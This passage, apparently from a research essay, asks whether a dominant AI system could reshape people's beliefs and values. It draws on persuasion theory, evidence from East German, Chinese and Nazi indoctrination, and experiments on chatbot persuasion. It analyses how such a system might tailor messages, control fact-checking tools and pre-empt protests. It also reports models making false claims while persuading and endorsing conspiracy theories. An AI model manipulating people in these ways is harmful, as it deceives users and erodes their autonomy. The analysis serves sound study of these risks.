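which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She reaches 70 correct verdicts, exactly as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

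The same method works on the resident who was deciding whether to support clearing a forest. She thought the land was 60% likely to be living forest, and given her values, she would support clearing it if that probability fell to 25% or less. Imagine 45 such sites, 27 living forest and 18 scrub. After an honest, thorough survey, she would support clearing only the 18 scrub sites. The system could instead order a quick winter survey that classifies all 18 scrub sites and 6 of the forests as scrub. Each site classified as scrub would then have a 6 in 24, or 25%, chance of being living forest, so she would support clearing all 24.

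The model also has a limit. The judge ends up certain of innocence in 40% of cases and at 50% in the other 60%, so her average belief is

$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

which is what she believed at the start. This holds for any investigation, because a rational listener who knows how the source selects its evidence allows for the selection. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality imposes no other limit: for any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting belief, some investigation produces it.

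So a selective source can change what people do without changing what they believe on average. If the girl in the city always knew how the system chose her news and always updated correctly, thirty years of that news would have no predictable effect on her beliefs. She could still be badly wrong about a particular forest, because the average covers all the ways the evidence might have turned out. Her core values wouldn't change, since the model holds the listener's goals fixed.

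The prosecutor's duty to report honestly helps him. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other communication game would let him gain more from a rational judge, even one in which he could lie freely, because she would then trust him less.

### Ways around the limit

A source can lastingly shift average belief only if its listeners misjudge how it selects evidence or if it also sets what they believe at the start. For example, if the judge took every "guilty" result at face value, she would think 60% of defendants were guilty, twice the true figure.

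Experiments suggest that many people make this kind of mistake. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them further numbers, favouring those on the same side of 100 as their guess. Participants knew this rule and had answered control questions about it.

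In one round, a participant who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The mean answer was 119, compared with 110 in a control group whose screens showed a 70 in place of each hidden number. Many participants seemed to ignore the hidden numbers completely. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't reduce the error, but a reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut it by about half.

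Enke concludes that what people don't see often fails to come to mind. This would help keep people from thinking of options that are hidden from them, although the experiment tested numbers, not options. In an investment game, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (*Everyday Econometricians*, 2024) also found that people learning from others' results take far too little account of how those results were selected.

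In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which one player could withhold information from another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. This is more encouraging than Enke's result with feedback, but in the city the system would provide most of the feedback. The games were also short, with little at stake, and people who have lived under censorship for years may have learned to be far more suspicious.

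The other way around the limit is to set the starting belief. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty, as before, but the judge's schooling has taught her to expect 45%. Out of 100 defendants, she expects 45 to be guilty and 55 innocent. The investigation can then return "guilty" for all the guilty defendants and for nine elevenths of the innocent ones, which she would expect to be 45 people. She will still think a defendant with that result is 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough for her to convict. In reality 70 are innocent, so the prosecutor convicts about 57 of them along with the 30 who are guilty, for a total of about 87 convictions instead of 60. If her schooling had taught her to expect 50%, she would convict everyone without an investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow take the starting belief as given and assume that both sides share it, but a system that runs the schools could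 choose it. The girl could then reason perfectly about every news story for thirty years and still believe what the system taught her when she was six, as long as nothing in the news tested that belief.

### One source or several

If the defendant has a lawyer who wants acquittals and can also order tests, the lawyer will order one, because the prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt and any further informative test will sometimes push her below that. Whenever she is unsure, one side gains by telling her more, so the testing ends only when she knows the truth. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that persuaders with opposed interests typically reveal everything, however many there are. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that a single persuader used misleading evidence much as the prosecutor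 does, while two competing persuaders revealed more in total.

Competition doesn't always lead senders to reveal more information, though. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2017) shows that its effect depends on what information each sender can provide. Roughly, competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones would if each can bring about any more informative outcome that is possible, whatever the others reveal. A lawyer who can't get the evidence, for example, doesn't meet this condition.

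Other assumptions matter as well:

- The senders need opposed interests for the argument about the lawyer to work. A second prosecutor who also wanted convictions would have no reason to add anything, and neither would a second news channel that served the same system.
- They need to be able to coordinate their evidence freely, reveal it at the same time and avoid randomising their strategies. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, construct examples in which adding a sender loses information when any one of these assumptions fails.
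- The proof that opposed senders reveal everything relies on a condition that, as Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, point out, cannot hold when there are more possible states of the world than actions. A referendum offers two actions, but the facts about a tram line can differ in thousands of ways.

Collina and colleagues offer a different condition for AI systems. They consider a doctor who consults several AI advisers, each of which wants good treatment but also favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. No adviser shares the doctor's goal exactly, but the biases cancel out on average. More generally, they ask whether some weighted sum of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's own:

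$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y) + c \approx u_A(a,y)$$

*U* with the subscript *i* is how much adviser *i* values action *a* in state of the world *y*, and *u* with the subscript *A* is how much the user values it. The weights *w* can't be negative, and *c* is a constant. If the condition holds, and a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, then competition among the flawed advisers leads her there too. The condition can fail if all the advisers are biased in the same direction, for example if each prefers that people rely more on AI. A single adviser has no others to offset its bias, so it would have to share the user's goal.

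Competition over how to interpret the facts is less useful. According to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, it favours accounts that make the facts look unsurprising, which gives people little reason to change their minds. Rival persuaders may therefore protect people from being misled but also keep them from learning much.

A single ruler might keep opinion divided rather than push everyone towards the same view. Kunievsky models a ruler who needs a majority for each policy, can pay to shift opinion, and doesn't know which policy it will favour next year. If 80% of residents like trams, a ruler who later wanted to scrap them would have to win over 30% of the population. With support near 50%, it would need to persuade few people whichever policy it chose. In this model a lone ruler never moves opinion away from an even split, and it reaches that split faster when persuasion is cheaper. A ruler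 who expects a rival to take over has a reason to do the opposite, and build a majority that would be hard to overturn. The model applies only to a dominant AI system that still needs majorities, and it concerns opinions about policies, which could change while people's core values stayed the same.

### What an AI system would add to a censor's means

An AI system can tailor its message to each person, whereas a censor who controls every newspaper has to print one edition for everybody. Suppose the resident in the forest example has a neighbour who cares half as much about forests and would support clearing a site even if the chance of living forest were 50%. With one public survey, the system maximises their combined support by satisfying the stricter of the two, and both back clearing 24 of the 45 sites. With private surveys, it can report "scrub" to the neighbour for 12 more forests, so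 he supports clearing 36 sites while she still supports 24. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find a similar advantage when the persuader supplies interpretations. In some cases, private messages persuade two people when no public message could persuade both.

People can undermine tailoring by comparing what they were told. If the system told the neighbour "scrub" and told her "forest", the two of them could work out that the site was living forest. Tailoring would work better if they seldom discussed such things, or discussed them only with their assistants.

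It could also measure its effects continuously. Kunievsky describes older tools of persuasion, such as school curricula and public broadcasting, as blunt and slow, whereas AI can generate messages, test them and adapt them as people respond. This precision would matter in the prosecutor's case. If he aims to make the judge 50% sure of guilt and she requires 55%, she acquits everyone instead of convicting 60% of defendants. If he aims for 60% to be safe, she convicts only 50% of them. A system that observed how each resident reacted to thousands of messages could leave much smaller safety margins.

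Finally, a dominant AI system could control the tools people use to check its claims. A judge who has just seen a "guilty" result is equally inclined towards either verdict, so, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note, even a little extra information would be valuable to her. A traditional censor has to keep such information out by jamming foreign radio and seizing books. In the city, a resident who doubts a survey would ask her assistant or use the search engine, and the system that ordered the survey runs both. It could choose what she finds and explain what it means, a combination that *The Design and Interpretation of Information* models for a single sender. It would also decide whether she got a reminder like Enke's to think about what she wasn't seeing. Residents could still see for themselves that a tram was late, but few could time every ambulance or recognise an endangered beetle.

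## What states with near-monopolies on information achieved

Several governments have controlled their country's schools, newspapers and broadcasting for years, and researchers have measured what people who lived under them came to want. The hardest part is finding a baseline, because nobody can observe the same country without the regime. Researchers have compared people from communist East Germany with West Germans, Chinese pupils who got a new textbook with those who started high school just too early to get it, and Germans who grew up under Hitler with those born too early or too late to do so.

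### Forty-five years of a communist state

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under communist rule, and the state directed their schools, press, television and jobs. After reunification they had the same laws and welfare system as West Germans. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) examined whether East and West Germans still wanted different things from the state. They used an annual survey of the same German households. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should provide financial security for families and for people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. Answers could range from "only the state" to "only private forces". West Germans gave about 11,400 sets of answers and East Germans about 7,000.

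In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to give the job wholly or mostly to the state than West Germans with similar incomes, education and occupations. Some of this was self-interest, because the East was poorer and people in poor regions gain from redistribution even if their own incomes are good. But when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln controlled for the public money flowing into each region, the gap shrank by only about a quarter.

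Part of the rest may have come from beliefs. East Germans were much more likely to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out, which is a reason to want the state to help. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also think that people had got used to a state that provided everything. That would be closer to a change in values, because it's hard to name a fact that would undo it.

The gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002, depending on the question. About two thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that if the gap kept narrowing at that pace, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

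The pace of convergence wasn't constant. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans still leaned more towards the state, and on four of the five questions the gap had not narrowed significantly since 2002. At the rate of those fifteen years, East and West Germans would need another 98 years to agree about support for the sick. People who answered in all three rounds had, on average, stopped converging. Even among people born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those with a parent from the East leaned more towards the state on two of the questions, though being born in the East made no clear difference by itself.

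West Germans are an imperfect baseline, though. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, point out that the border followed old provincial boundaries and that the regions on either side already differed. In the national election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 25.4% in those that became West Germany. About a fifth of East Germans also moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed were probably more receptive to communism. East Germans might therefore have wanted more from the state in 1997 even without 45 years of communist rule.

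The gap between East and West was smaller among younger Germans. It was 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who were still children or teenagers at reunification, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute the difference to the number of years people spent under communism. The politics of the 1920s could explain some of the gap among the oldest, who grew up closest to that time, but not why individual East Germans moved towards Western views after 1990. Becker and colleagues also accept that communism had some lasting effect on political preferences.

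The comparison can't separate the effects of propaganda from those of daily life. East Germans heard that the state should look after everyone, and they also got their jobs and pensions from it.

### A new politics textbook in China

A Chinese school reform comes much closer to changing only what people were told. Between 2004 and 2010, one province after another introduced new high school textbooks, each starting with the pupils who entered that year. Pupils one year ahead kept the old books until they graduated. The government intended the new politics course to shape pupils' opinions and published its aims, so researchers could compare the results with them.

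*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces, who had left school one to four years earlier. The researchers compared students from the same province who had studied different textbooks, and adjusted for differences between school years that also appeared where the textbook hadn't changed. When shown the covers of both textbooks, about 94% of students picked the one that their province and starting year predicted.

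Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more, thought bribery was less common, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were around 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, that moves a student from the middle of the group to between the 54th and 58th percentile.

Cantoni and colleagues also estimated a persuasion rate, the percentage of students who held a view because of the new book, out of those who wouldn't have held it otherwise. The median rate across outcomes was 8%, and more than a quarter of outcomes had rates above 20%. Earlier researchers had put the persuasion rate of the American channel Fox News at roughly 3 to 8%. Students' trust in banks, charities and people at large stayed the same, so the new book didn't make them more trusting in general.

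The government also wanted students to identify with a Chinese nation that includes the ethnic minorities, and to care more about the environment. Neither attitude changed significantly. Views on the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction, perhaps because students thought protecting it would slow economic growth, which the government also wanted, or because the textbooks gave it little space. So the clearest successes were largely in changing beliefs, such as how honest officials are, while the aims closest to core values mostly failed. A girl in the imaginary city who used such a textbook might come to trust the system's forest surveys without caring more or less about forests.

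These figures probably understate what schools can do, because they compare two official courses. The old textbook came from the Communist Party too, and both groups had already spent years in state schools. The sample could also bias the figures in either direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Peking University takes the country's best pupils, who may absorb textbooks better than most, but it also has a reputation for liberal and critical students, who may be harder to persuade.

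### Growing up under the Nazis

The Nazis controlled German schools for only twelve years, yet Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, found traces of Nazi teaching more than half a century later. They used general population surveys from 1996 and 2006, with about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They counted someone as a committed anti-Semite if that person chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions about Jews, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

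About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6% of people born at other times. The difference was 5.8 percentage points after adjustment for education and other characteristics. People born in the 1930s also had a more hostile average attitude, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale. The youngest were six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth don't find an effect at that age implausible, because psychologists have found that preschool children already favour their own group and dislike others.

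Men born in the 1920s had more years of Nazi schooling, but they did not include an unusually high share of committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. As evidence, they show that fewer men of that age survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity, and that women born in the 1920s did include an unusually high share of committed anti-Semites.

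Nazi indoctrination worked best where people already agreed with it. Growing up under the Nazis produced many more committed anti-Semites in towns where openly anti-Semitic parties had done well in German elections between 1890 and 1912 than in towns where those parties had found few voters. Voigtländer and Voth think this is partly because people more readily accept what supports their existing views (confirmation bias).

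They also looked at the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in each town. None of these predicted extra anti-Semitism in the generation that grew up under the regime. From this they infer that schools and youth organisations were probably what mattered. This is reasonable but indirect, because every town had Nazi schools and a Hitler Youth, so there were no towns without them to compare. A child in a town with few radios also got the same message from many other sources.

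Besides their schooling, Germans born in the 1930s shared a childhood of bombing, defeat and occupation, which may have left some of them bitter for reasons that had little to do with school. That bitterness would not easily explain why the effect was so much larger where anti-Semitic parties had once been popular, but it could account for part of the effect.

About nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites when interviewed. By then they had spent fifty years or more in a country that no longer taught racial hatred, so the survey measures how much anti-Semitism remained rather than how common it was in 1945.

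### When other sources were within reach

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether people would seek out censored information if they could get it. They followed university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave randomly chosen students free software that opened the uncensored internet. Nearly half of these students never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

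Some students also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news, such as quizzes with prizes. They started reading it and continued after the encouragement stopped. Their knowledge changed, and they became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. They passed on only a little of what they had learned to the people they lived with. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people gained access to the open internet.

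The experiment shares the main weakness of the textbook study, which is that students at an elite university may not resemble other people. Much of what changed was also what students reported about their own views and plans. Still, the experiment suggests that a system governing the city might not need to hide much information if most residents never look for it. It also suggests that opinions that change when people read the news for a few months probably rested on beliefs, as did the opinions of the resident who thought the forest was scrub.

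East Germans watched West German television every evening, and this may have helped the regime. Most of the country could receive it, but the signal didn't reach the area around Dresden. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), the political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this gap in reception, along with survey data that the East German government had kept secret, to study the effect of the broadcasts. They found that people with access to West German television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime. They argue that people watched it mainly for entertainment, which made life under communism easier to bear.

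The method assumes that people around Dresden didn't differ from other East Germans in other ways that affected their politics, which is hard to prove. But people in areas without the signal also applied more often for permission to leave the country, which is consistent with the survey. The effect may even have lasted into later investments. East Germans are less likely than West Germans to own shares, but Becker and colleagues describe research finding that East Germans who had no Western television invest more than other East Germans, as do those who lived with heavy pollution or religious repression. If Kern and Hainmueller are right, the city's system could safely let residents watch foreign films, and might do better to encourage it.

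### Preference falsification and the surprise of 1989

The East Germans in Kern and Hainmueller's data answered the survey shortly before their government collapsed. In the autumn of 1989 huge crowds demonstrated in Leipzig and other cities, and the Wall opened on 9 November. In the free election of March 1990, the successor to the ruling party won about 16% of the vote. Many people had either changed their minds within months or never meant what they said.

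Kuran argues that preference falsification explains much of the surprise. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he supposes that each person will oppose the government in public once enough others do, and that people differ in how many is enough. Take a society of ten people and write down the percentage of open opponents that each would need to see before joining them:

$$0,\ 20,\ 20,\ 30,\ 40,\ 50,\ 60,\ 70,\ 80,\ 100$$

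The first person protests whatever the others do, which makes 10% of the society. Nobody else will join at 10%, so the protest stops there. Now suppose that one of the two people who needed 20% has a bad week and will settle for 10%:

$$0,\ 10,\ 20,\ 30,\ 40,\ 50,\ 60,\ 70,\ 80,\ 100$$

This person joins, which brings the share protesting to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. An opinion poll the day before would have found 90% support for the government in both societies.

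Even the people living in these states would have struggled to foresee a revolution. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, the Allensbach Institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

An outsider can therefore learn very little from the level of support in a survey under such a regime. Comparisons between groups are safer. If everyone at Peking University exaggerates their trust in the police by the same amount, the difference between students with the old textbook and students with the new one stays correct. But the new textbook might have taught students which answers were safe, in which case Cantoni and colleagues would have measured better pretence rather than changed views. They have some evidence against this. Many students admitted to low trust in the police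 and in local government, and the effect was no different among cautious students, who had the most reason to give safe answers. Kern and Hainmueller's result would likewise be spurious only if people with Western television were more inclined to pretend than people without it.

The two studies of German attitudes after reunification and after the war mostly avoid the problem, because interviewers questioned people after the regimes had fallen. But social pressure now discourages anti-Semitic answers, so Voigtländer and Voth may have undercounted people with anti-Semitic views.

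East Germans dropped the ruling party in 1989, as soon as they safely could. In the 1997 survey results, they were still more likely than West Germans to want the state to look after people. The East German government had failed to make most of its citizens loyal, but it had very likely changed what they wanted from any government.

### Who changed, and in which attitudes

These regimes affected adults as well as children. The Nazi results point to early childhood, and the Chinese results come from pupils in their teens. But the gap between East and West Germans was widest among people who had spent most of their adult lives under communism, including some who were already adults when it began. Earlier regional differences may have widened that gap, so it's weaker evidence about adults than it seems. It still counts against the idea that a system would have to wait for a new generation before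 it could change what people want, though one country can't settle how stable adult values are.

The kind of attitude seems to matter as much as age. Becker and colleagues review research showing that East and West Germans' trust in public institutions converged after reunification, while trust in other people stayed lower in the East. East Germans also kept more egalitarian views about the roles of men and women, with no sign of convergence. East German institutions had encouraged mothers to work while West Germany's discouraged it, and approval of women working was strongest in areas where women's employment had grown most.

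This pattern suggests that the most durable changes came from how people lived, and that what they read or heard had less effect on its own. Millions of East German women had jobs, and their children grew up thinking that normal. The regime presumably put at least as much effort into praising the party, but this had achieved little by 1990. A dominant AI system that both governed and informed people could change what they want in the same way, by arranging their working days. The usual form of the claim, however, is that it would change them mainly by controlling information.

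The Nazi case is the exception, because the state deliberately taught racial hatred and that hatred outlasted the state. It also spread beyond the pupils. Voigtländer and Voth found that in places where the indoctrination had been most effective, even people born after 1945, and those born after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than the old voting records would predict. A short, intense campaign aimed at children can evidently affect beliefs for two generations, though only in a minority, and mostly where similar prejudice was already common.

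### How a dominant AI system would differ

One advantage a dominant AI system would have over all these states is its knowledge of what people really think. Communist officials in 1989 couldn't see who was about to join a protest, because people hid their views from everyone. A system that talks to each resident every day could notice when someone who would once have joined a protest only after 20% of the population had joined would now do so at 10%. It could then fix that person's complaint or keep the first protest out of the news. Residents who suspected this would start to pretend to their assistants too, but it would be hard to keep pretending to something that helps them with their jobs and marriages.

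The city's system could also overcome parents' influence on their children. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who thought that children born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents resisted it. Some parents did, and towns without a tradition of anti-Semitism proved more resistant. Unlike the city's system, those states had no way to answer a child's questions at home after a parent had disagreed with the teacher.

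Tailoring the message to each person might matter even more. Nazi schools taught the same hatred everywhere and succeeded mainly where people were already inclined to it. If indoctrination worked because it matched people's existing views, a system that started from each resident's own views would escape one of indoctrination's main limits. No state has done this, so the size of the gain is unknown.

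Other differences would weaken an AI system's influence. States worked through people whom children admired or feared, and through friends who wore the same uniform. A child may not take values from software as she would from a youth leader, even if the software is patient and well informed. States also used police and informers to enforce what they taught, and a system that relied only on information would have neither.

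Intention is another difference. The Nazis set out to make children hate, and 45 of the 105 pages in the official handbook for schooling the Hitler Youth were about racial ideology. A system that seeks only high approval ratings would have no such programme. It might push people in one direction this year and another the next, as their complaints changed. Even with a programme and three years of lessons, the Chinese government didn't get its pupils to care more about the environment.

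## What present AI systems have been shown to change

Researchers who study today's AI systems can create their own baseline, which historians of East Germany can't. They randomly choose who talks to a persuasive chatbot, then compare those people with the ones who don't. But the exposure usually lasts minutes instead of decades.

An experiment on AI persuasion might show that people's opinions changed immediately after a conversation, that the change lasted for months, or that a core value changed. Discussions of AI persuasion often treat these as one finding. There is plenty of evidence for immediate changes in opinion, but few researchers have followed people for months, and few have measured core values.

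### Opinions right after a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, told each model which side to argue for, and collected 76,977 responses. Averaged across versions of the experiment, people moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For people who disagreed with the model's side at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. Conversations were also 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so an assistant that talks to people would probably influence them more than a newspaper under the same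 control.

The models were most persuasive when they gave people facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on information shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But when one version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, only 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, against 78% when it followed other instructions.

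Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against tailoring being one of a dominant system's great advantages. But the models had at most a participant's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine personal details such as age and party, while the city's system would have had information about the girl going back to when she was six.

AI models can now persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten UK policy questions and had about eight paid hours to prepare. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI models shifted people's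 views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

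People's views of well-known politicians are harder to change. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens to talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot for about six minutes moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. When the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their own elections, chatbots moved people who opposed their candidate by roughly 10 points.

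Few of the Americans changed how they planned to vote. They also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), which may have made them more guarded. Even so, the American shifts were larger than the average effect of political advertising (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

### Writing help and history summaries

Most residents of the city would ask their assistants for help with a letter or a school essay, and would rarely debate trams with them. An assistant can also influence people while helping them write. In experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026, Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others had a deliberately biased AI suggest how to finish their sentences.

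People who had a biased AI auto-complete assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people without it, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Warnings didn't reduce the shift. Naaman's team told people that the AI was biased, either before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Suspicion does make people harder to persuade in some settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. Perhaps a warning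 works better if it names the side the AI favors, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. In the city, the system itself would have to issue the warning.

An AI model can also shift people's opinions without being told to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia text, and others read what GPT-4o wrote when asked to act as a historian and teacher. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

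Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.57. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it was no longer significant when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. When they told GPT-4o to write from a liberal point of view, its readers averaged 3.67, and when they told it to write from a conservative one, its readers averaged 3.36. Wikipedia has its own slant, so the experiment measures the gap between two sources, not how far either is from neutral. But the gap is what matters for the city, because a system that replaced every other history book would replace their slants with its own. *AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release, suggests that such effects "could compound" if somebody often asks chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't test this, because people read the summaries once and gave their opinions immediately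 afterwards.

### What is left weeks or months later

Most of the shift in opinion usually fades, and it can fade quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes, either with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy or with another bot about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made people 9.75 points warmer towards them, but most of that warmth had gone a week later. Other researchers waited longer:

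| Subject of the conversation | Follow-up | Share of the shift that was left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | about a third | *Synthetic Contact with AI* |
| US presidential candidates | 1 month | about a third | Vargiu and Nai, on Lin and colleagues |
| UK policies, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36 to 42% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| UK policies, with newer models | 5 to 10 months | about 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |

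The last of these is the longest follow-up. The researchers questioned 2,782 people again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The remaining AI effect is very small, but it came from a single conversation of about 14 minutes.

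In another test by the same team, people who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while people who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered everyone a new chance to donate four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either conversation. By Bowles's test, in which a changed preference continues to explain what people do in new settings, the AI increased donations without making people more generous.

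Some effects partly persist. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most of the effects of AI conversations on polarisation had disappeared by the follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI posing as a political opponent who agreed with them still held less polarised views on the issues.

### Opinions and core values

Many of these shifts in opinion probably came from changed beliefs. The AI models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, which can change a person's opinion without changing her core values, as in the forest example. The experiments can't confirm this, because they measured agreement with a single score, which depends on both what people believe and what they care about.

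*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* examined moral judgments, which are closer to core values. Its 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager's decision to promote a relative who performs badly. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Initially low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Initially high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 after two weeks.

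The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Average ratings for the control scenarios barely moved, but those scenarios mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. The researchers report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation for their results. A bigger limitation is that they asked about the same scenarios each time, while someone whose core values had changed should judge new cases differently too. The chatbot also had only small and inconsistent effects on how severely people wanted to punish even the acts they had discussed with it.

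Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured general values directly with a standard psychological questionnaire. Each of 200 American adults completed three rounds, in which they read about a real person's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a version of the questionnaire. In the second round, before writing their advice, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed set of considerations that AI had written. The researchers instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

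Even so, the people who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests, as opposed to values that concern other people, than the readers did. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, it had shrunk almost to nothing. Without that third dilemma, it could have looked as if ten minutes with a chatbot had changed people's values.

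Rahman and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing a person's lasting order of values, which usually changes over years, from the values active during a particular judgment. On this account, the chatbots briefly changed which values people had in mind, much as the settled dispositions model would predict. But the paper also cites earlier research in which a single 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Nobody seems to have tested a similar exercise with a chatbot and followed people's general values for months.

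### A week of ordinary conversations

Participants in experiments don't choose the topic and usually have no personal stake in it. To see what happens in ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A "severe" rating for value judgments meant that the user was systematically handing moral decisions over to Claude.

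Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them. Milder cases were much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion.

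Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they immediately regretted. The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgment.

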